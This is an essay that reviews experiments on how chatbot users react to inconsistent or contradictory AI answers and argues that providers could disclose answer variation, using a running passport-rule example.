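A person who asks a question once sees one fluent answer. However carefully she reads it, she can't see whether the AI would give a conflicting answer if she asked again.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in several wordings, starting a new conversation each time, and some answers supported the sacrifice while others opposed it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one, along with a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a person can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

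Participants leaned towards whichever side their answer took, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Telling them that it came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice. That alone proves little, because the advice might have changed only one judgment in five. But the judgments that people thought they would have made on their own also leaned towards the advice, usually by just as much, so many of them had taken the chatbot's view for their own. (The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. This may exaggerate the effect, since people who ignore advice are more likely to forget it.)

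No participant in this experiment saw the chatbot contradict itself, so we can't learn from it how people respond when they notice a contradiction. Two friends could have asked ChatGPT the same question that week and come away with opposite views, and neither would have had a reason to doubt the chatbot unless they compared answers.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a similar experiment in Japan and added a comparison group of 111 people who got no advice. Among the about 1,800 people who did get advice, a single piece of it shifted judgments in the switch version and choices between two surgeons, but had no clear effect in the bridge version. Because GPT-4 wrote both sides on request, the experiment tested how persuasive one answer is, not how often a chatbot contradicts itself. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with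 or without justification* (2025), a follow-up to the original experiment, found that the advice influenced people even when the chatbot gave no reasons.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many people would ask an AI again. In the study, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta and could write a follow-up question. When Theta gave only a right answer, 71% wrote one. That fell to 28% when it added an explanation, and to 13% when it added both an explanation and links to sources, so fewer people followed up when the answer looked more complete.

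Chatbots usually explain their answers, so 28% is probably the most relevant of these figures. Even that overstates how often people repeat a question, because most follow-up questions don't ask the original one again in a new conversation. But suppose 28% of travellers did ask the passport question a second time. A chatbot that answers yes 80% of the time would contradict itself for 32% of them, so only about 9% of all travellers would get contradictory answers.

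Participants were not keen to compare Theta's answers with other sources either. Half of the answers came with links, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one.

### Contradictions inside one answer

Kim and colleagues first ran a study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants accepted ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right. They overrelied on it when it was wrong, accepting it in 9 of 13 cases.

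Some participants noticed inconsistencies and responded well. One was checking whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and got the right answer. But when the researchers had everyone try again with suggested follow-up prompts, participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

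The researchers registered their analysis plan before running the next experiment, which had 308 participants. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. People agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So a contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but people still usually ended up with the wrong answer.

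This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and ChatGPT happened to write them that way. Because the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, people may just have had better hunches about those three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether contradictions would also turn people away from a right answer.

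In all three cases, the contradictory detail also revealed the correct answer. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. A reader who divided the two figures learned that the share is about half, and that Theta had made a mistake. The traveller, who gets only a yes in one conversation and a no in another, has no such detail to show which answer is right.

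Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, fixed the problem of random assignment by writing contradictions into both right and wrong answers. They gave the answers to 604 people who used chatbots at most twice a week. One response said that scuba diving is possible at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has banned it, then that tour companies offer it. Participants agreed with consistent responses 85% of the time and with inconsistent ones 62%. Agreement fell more, from 87% to 57%, among those who had first watched a five-minute video presenting language models as machines. Videos presenting the models as tools or companions had no such effect.

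Contradictions reduce reliance, but we can't tell from the fall in agreement from 85% to 62% how many people noticed them. Suppose that people who missed the contradiction still agreed 85% of the time. If those who noticed it picked an answer at random, about two-thirds of people must have noticed. If they always chose the opposite answer, only 27% did. Highlighting the conflict would mainly help in the second case, because most people would otherwise miss it.

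### Several answers side by side

A 2024 experiment came closer to the traveller's situation by showing 252 people separate answers to the same question. The researchers first collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers by repeating a question, rewording it or asking whether the last answer was correct. They found five patterns of difference. In one, the main answers differed. In three others, the main answers matched, but one response gave more supporting details than the other, gave different ones, or said more about the same ones. In the most common pattern, only the wording differed.

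In the experiment, the researchers asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, each naming either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. People who got conflicting passages rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on comprehension questions. Both effects are small, and the gain in comprehension appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were right. Because people scored higher when more of their passages were right, the "comprehension" score partly measured whether they had ended up with the true answer.

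Conflict between passages improved comprehension when people read two passages but not when they read three. The extra reading may have tired them, but many participants who read three also chose the answer that most of the passages gave. One participant was confident the answer was Germany because two of the three passages mentioned it. When two passages each name a different country, there is no majority, so the reader has to think about what the passages say.

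Among people whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer when all the passages agreed or there was only one. When the passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. They switched about as often when the majority was wrong (11 of 16) as when it was right (27 of 38).

That 70% is the share of people who chose the majority answer, not a credence. It only happens to be close to 0.71, the credence that a two-to-one split deserves in the three-kinds model. If everyone had a credence of 0.71 in the majority answer, everyone should have chosen it. The people who stayed with their own guess may have been sensibly relying on what they knew, or may just have been stubborn.

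*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Their questionnaire ratings of trust, effort and how human the system seemed did not differ significantly between the three formats. With 19 people spread over four different questions, the study could easily have missed a sizeable effect, so this isn't evidence that seeing ten answers makes no difference.

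The interviews are more useful because they show people drawing opposite conclusions when the model's answers disagreed. One participant decided that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, took the different answers as a sign that it was "really knowledgeable", whether or not all of its facts were true. A third found varied answers more lifelike. Agreement also impressed people, and one participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google."

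One of the questions was a puzzle about three women, Keira, Clarissa and Olive, which asked who has an elder brother. It can't be Keira, because she is the oldest in her family. Swoopes and colleagues print a set of ten answers, of which eight begin by naming Keira and two name Clarissa, the right answer. The split is the same as in the traveller's case, and the majority is wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones should find the puzzle easy, but counting votes would have misled a user here. Reading the reasoning might have helped, because several of the answers that name Keira also point out that her brother must be younger than her.

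### When there is no contradiction to notice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell that an advisor is unreliable when it doesn't contradict itself. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a given answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

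| | Persuaded in the fifth conversation, after four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 95% | 61% |
| Students got no feedback | 90% | 89% |

Without feedback, the advisor lost no influence after four wrong answers in a row. The student had been unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easy, but the pattern held in a third experiment that used the question each student was most confidently right about. With feedback, the advisor talked 67% of students out of the right answer after a perfect record and 21% after a dismal one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

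The students who got no feedback had some sense of how accurate the advisor was. On a seven-point scale of how often the advisor was wrong, they gave the one that was always wrong an average of 4.0 and the one that was always right 3.0. Yet they followed both advisors equally often. Noticing errors and adjusting to them are separate steps, and a survey about trust alone can miss cases where people do the first without the second.

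When instructed to persuade, GPT-4.5 is a more dangerous advisor than an ordinary chatbot, whose errors are mostly not deliberate. But if a chatbot defends a self-consistent error well, users have little to go on until they look the answer up. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell when errors came to light, so a new user who never checks anything may keep her initial trust.

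Even after discovering errors, many people report little change in their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people who had run into false statements from chatbots, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Unchanged trust can be reasonable. One participant described "great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism", and someone who already expects a chatbot to be wrong one time in ten has no reason to trust it less after one error in ten answers. These self-reports also don't show how people treated the next answer.

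### Too little, too much or the wrong cues

It is hard to say whether people react to contradictions too weakly or too strongly, because that depends on how often contradictory answers are wrong. Two of the experiments set that rate at opposite extremes.

| | Kim and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with consistent explanations | 83% (wrong answers only) | 85% |
| Agreement with inconsistent explanations | 70% (wrong answers only) | 62% |
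| Share of inconsistent responses that were wrong | 100% | 50% |
| Share of all responses that were wrong | 50% | 50% |

Someone who knew how Kim and colleagues' materials worked would have rejected every inconsistent response. Someone who knew how Chen and colleagues' worked would not have treated a contradiction as a sign of error, apart from anything the conflicting details revealed about the subject. By that standard, Kim and colleagues' participants reacted far too little to inconsistency, and Chen and colleagues' reacted too much. But the participants had no way of knowing which situation they were in, so neither result shows that they reasoned badly.

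The experiments described here measured agreement and ratings of trust or ability, so none of them establishes that people discount inconsistent advice too much. To test that, researchers would have to tell people a chatbot's record, ask for a probability before and after showing them a set of repeated answers, and compare the change with what the record supports. In the three-kinds model, for example, an eight-to-two split should leave the traveller slightly more confident than a single yes did, so a user alarmed by the two noes would be overreacting.

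There is better evidence that people sometimes discount advice too little. When 70% of readers accept a response's conclusion even though the response contains the figures that refute it, most of them have missed something they could have used. The students who kept following an advisor that was always wrong also did worse as a result, but they got no feedback, so it is less clear what they should have done differently.

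The best-supported criticism is that people rely on the wrong cues. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students saw only a message that claimed an answer was correct, without arguing for it. Of these students, 17% gave up a right answer they had been sure of, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The advisor was wrong in both cases, so the extra persuasion came entirely from how well it argued. Similarly, when Theta gave no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, but also with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

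Links to sources worked better. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with its wrong ones from 78% to 68%. These links were real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's links aren't always. Even so, when Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link chose the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none.

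## Should models disclose how much their answers vary?

The traveller needed ten conversations to learn that her chatbot's answers split eight to two. The company that runs the chatbot could have told her in the first one by putting her question to the model ten times at once, comparing the answers, and showing her the split along with one of the answers. The model can't report the split by itself because it has no access to the answers it would give in other conversations.

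The argument for disclosure is that a provider can easily find out how much an AI's answers vary, which matters to users but which they would otherwise rarely see. In the three-kinds model, a traveller who could check an answer only by queueing at the consulate did better once she knew how ten answers had split, because she could skip the queue when at least nine agreed. The provider may already have the evidence. If a thousand travellers ask about the same rule in a month, the thousand answers show how much the AI varies.

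Older models often gave one answer without showing that their answers varied. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, each of a set of factual questions repeatedly. On 46% of the questions, the repeated answers included different options, but the model's top-choice answer gave only one.

Users usually get a general warning that chatbots can make mistakes, which Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe as ubiquitous on the major platforms. The warning is the same whether the traveller asks for the capital of France or for a small country's passport rules, so it can't help her decide which answer to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information. People who saw the messages trusted chatbots less, but were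 no more confident about deciding when to use one (3.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.97 for people who saw no message).

### Objections to disclosure

The obvious objection is that ten answers need about ten times as much computing as one. They don't take ten times as long, because the provider can generate them at the same time. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, a single answer took 1.6 seconds on average, and ten answers plus a summary took 3.7. With models that reason before they answer, the ten answers and summary took 7 seconds. Agents are more expensive, and Mehta puts the price of running one three times on a research question at 3 to 15 cents.

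A provider could save money by sampling several answers only when a mistake would be serious, and not for requests like a birthday poem. It could also start with three answers and go on to ten only if those differ, which takes 4.5 answers on average in the three-kinds model. But when two of the ten answers would be no, the first three are all yes 47% of the time, and the traveller would then never hear about the noes.

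Overload is easier to avoid. One sentence can report the split, with the full answers behind a link for anyone who wants them.

False reassurance is a more serious problem. A model that makes the same error every time also produces perfect agreement, and some people will stop checking when they see it. In Wind and colleagues' radiology tests, the models' answers had an average stability of 93 out of 100, but only 73.5% were right. To avoid false reassurance, a provider could disclose only disagreement, which is usually the stronger evidence, but users would soon learn that an unflagged answer had passed a test. As the finance tests showed, that would justify a little extra confidence, but less than a green tick would suggest.

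Disclosure can also cause needless distrust, so the provider should group answers by meaning and report a difference only if it could change what the user does. Even then, a traveller who learns that answers split eight to two, and treats both as equally likely to be right, would be better off not knowing. The provider can reduce this risk by reporting how often the more common answer has been correct when answers split similarly.

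Companies will be tempted to improve any number they must disclose. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about passports in a single draw, with an 80% chance of yes at a temperature of 1. The chance rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.6% at 0.25, though lowering the temperature gives the model no new information about passports. A company could also raise its agreement rate by counting "yes" and "usually" as the same answer. Outside testers can make this harder by using the public product's settings and publishing accuracy alongside agreement.

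These objections are much stronger against putting a bare percentage on every answer than against telling users when the main answer varies in a way that matters. I can't see a good reason to keep that kind of variation from the traveller.

### Measuring the variation or asking the model about it

Asking the model how sure it is would take less computation than running it several times. Mehta tested this by asking three models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each of five runs on 100 questions. The table compares how well the ratings and the agreement between runs predicted errors, measured by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

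| Model | Agreement across runs | Self-rated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The models' ratings of themselves were hardly better than guessing. Agreement was also far from perfect, and combining it with the ratings didn't improve on agreement alone.

Perhaps a model could describe its possible answers instead of rating its confidence. Kirchhof and colleagues developed a test of such descriptions called SelfReflect. It hides a word in a fresh answer and has a second model predict the word, once after reading the description and once after reading fifty sampled answers. If the description is faithful, the two predictions should be much the same. Descriptions that models wrote without seeing any samples were, on the whole, no more faithful than the model's single top answer. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5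 72B's reasoning produced alternatives even though its sampled answers all agreed. But when models first generated ten answers and then summarised them, nearly all produced more faithful descriptions.

Newer models still mispredict their own behavior. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a small programming task was to use any of a list of standard functions. It predicted 92%, but only one of its five solutions used one. A misleading sentence added to an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the sentence would make no difference. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, and models showed some skill across the whole benchmark. Training improved three families of open models,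 but the researchers found no consistent sign that the models had gained special access to their own workings.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, one of which measured how often they abandoned right answers when a user pushed back. Across all nine, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, or almost none. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way on any subject. Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no more knowledge of their own particular habits. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced predictions that were at least as accurate and less flattering. So if the traveller asks her chatbot whether it would give the same answer tomorrow, she should give the reply little weight.

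### What the traveller could see

Once the provider has measured the variation, it can disclose it in several ways:

| Method | What appears on the traveller's screen |
|---|---|
| Several answers | Three or more full answers, side by side |
| Agreement rate | "Yes (8 of 10 answers)" |
| Marked claims | One answer, with "six months" highlighted |
| Confidence in words | "I'm not sure, but I think you need six months" |
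| Declining to answer | "My answers to this question conflict, so please check the official page" |

Showing several answers reveals the most variation but takes the longest to read. Swoopes and colleagues mention that Google's early chatbot Bard could show three at once. One participant in their study liked having ten because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". Choosing an answer you like is fine for advice on work-life balance, where participants were happier to see disagreement, but a traveller who doesn't want to renew her passport could also choose an answer that says she doesn't need to. A summary is quicker to read and can include each option and how often it came up. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, 76% of the summaries included the true answer, compared with 71% of the single answers, although a summary that names several candidates is more likely to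 include the right one.

An agreement rate is even shorter, but ten answers give only a rough estimate of how the model tends to answer. If eight of ten answers are yes, a 95% confidence interval for the model's chance of answering yes runs from 44% to 97%. Reporting "8 of 10" is better than reporting "80%" because it shows how small the sample was.

Marking individual claims suits long answers, where the visa fee may be the same every time while the passport rule changes. The provider splits the answer into claims, compares each one with the other sampled answers and highlights any that they contradict. *U-Space* (2026) describes two methods that could help. LUQ measures agreement between units of meaning across long answers, and the other method separates uncertainty about a claim from variation in its wording. The provider shouldn't mark a claim just because other answers leave it out,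 since an omission is a much weaker sign of error than a contradiction.

People may not use the marks as intended, though. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning made them check less elsewhere. Neither display reliably improved accuracy, nor did a single score for the whole answer. The researchers took their scores from the model's word probabilities and self-ratings, so marks based on repeated answers might be more useful. But any detailed marking could make the unmarked parts look as if someone had checked them.

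The most natural way for a model to disclose how much its answers vary is to express its confidence in words, but those words have to track the variation. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models to see whether each model at least used phrases like "I think" consistently by its own standard. For each sentence containing such a phrase, they measured how often the model's other answers contradicted it. Different phrases went with nearly the same level of consistency, and the level for a given phrase changed from one set of questions to another. The models seemed to rank phrases in a stable order, but for most of the models retested, this stability depended largely on including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets fell from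 0.86 to 0.39.

The order of a model's confidence phrases can also be misleading. In *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's "I think" has an average probability of 0.71 on one set of science questions, while "I'm confident" has 0.65. Many phrases share exactly the same figure, which suggests that some averages come from very few examples. A provider can avoid misleading users by first measuring how much the answers vary and then choosing words to match.

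A chatbot can protect users who would act without checking by declining to answer when agreement between its runs falls below a threshold set by the provider. When Mehta accepted GPT-5's answer only if all five runs matched, 90% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 80% normally. But this left 52% of the questions unanswered, and about 70% of the withheld answers must have been right. That might be acceptable for drug doses. In the passport example, requiring nine in ten runs to agree would withhold an answer that the traveller should be 85% confident in. Giving the traveller the answer with a warning and a link would be more helpful.

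### Does stated doubt help people decide?

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and gave most participants help from a fictitious AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, seemingly because they relied less on its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

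This result is encouraging, but the researchers added the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The benefit must have come from a general increase in caution. Such caution helps when an advisor is often wrong, but it could do harm when the advisor is nearly always right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied hedges that did carry information. Their 301 participants read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 to 0.60 on the same scale as Mehta's. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

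The researchers then looked at the cases where the wording ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") matched the model's internal confidence. People estimated more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers were no more accurate, since they could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know which answer to choose instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

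*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Disclosure is therefore likely to help most when the user can check the answer elsewhere, so a warning should come with a link to a good source. Links also lowered agreement with wrong answers in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues that used a fictitious chatbot, Theta.

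### Making answers match without making them right

A provider could also get rid of the inconsistency. Giving the model better evidence is a good way to do this because it removes errors too. When Wind and colleagues supplied a clinician's explanation of the relevant facts, the models' accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%.

Other methods make the answers match without correcting the errors. The provider can fix the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, so that the same question gets the same draws each time. It can store the first answer to a question and give it to everyone who asks that question. Or it can train the model to give the same answer to a question in every conversation, whether or not that answer is right.

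Suppose the provider fixes the seed and the traveller gets ten yes answers. The answers are ten copies of one draw, so in the three-kinds model her credence should stay at 0.82. If she doesn't know about the seed, she will reasonably raise it to 0.91. If the draw had been a no, she would have become just as confident of the opposite.

A method that improves accuracy can leave her worse off. Suppose the chatbot always gives the answer it would otherwise give most often. In the three-kinds model, this raises its accuracy from 82.4% to 86%. Acting on such an answer has an expected loss of 14, while queueing at the consulate has a loss of 12, so she queues every time. When she could see the variation, her average loss was 9.8, because she could tell which questions the chatbot was unsure about.

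Wind and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave models a report from an AI system that searches medical sources in several steps. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, and errors that could seriously harm a patient fell from 12.0% of answers to 10.3%. But the average stability of those errors rose from 88 to 93, so repeated sampling would have been less likely to reveal them. One likely reason is that the model read the same report each time, so anything misleading in it would affect every answer.

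There are good reasons to want uniform answers. For example, two passengers who ask an airline's chatbot about the same baggage rule should get the same reply. The provider can give everyone one answer and still sample others in the background to measure how much they vary. Before advertising a model as more consistent, the provider should test it on questions with known answers. If agreement has risen but accuracy hasn't, the change has only hidden the variation. Models trained for consistency, as Pres and colleagues propose, need the same test.

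### A disclosure for the passport question

For the eight-to-two split, the chatbot could write:

> I think you need six months left on your passport, but I'm not sure. Of the ten answers I generated to your question, eight were "yes, six months" and two were "no, it only has to cover your stay". This split shows how much my answers vary, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to be right. I recommend checking the immigration authority's page (linked here) before you book.

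The hedge is in the first person, which worked better in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment. With the minority answer included, the traveller knows what to look for on the official page.

Replacing the count with "80% likely to be true" would be a mistake, because the same agreement rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. Wind and colleagues likewise call their own score "a stability measure and not a calibrated probability of correctness". Answers with strong agreement were right slightly more than half the time for GPT-4.1 on Ding's science questions, but almost always for GPT-5 on Ku's older law school questions.

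To turn agreement into a probability, the provider has to calibrate it by checking how often answers with a given agreement rate are right. It could take 1,000 questions about entry rules with known answers, ask the chatbot each one ten times, and pick out those that split eight to two. In the three-kinds model, there would be about 76 of these, and the majority answer would be right on about 65, or 85%. The chatbot could then add, "When my answers about entry rules split this way, the more common one has been right about 85% of the time." With only 76 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 76% and 92%. The provider would also need to repeat the test for each new version of the chatbot.

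The traveller would still have to combine that figure with whatever else she knows, such as what her guidebook says.
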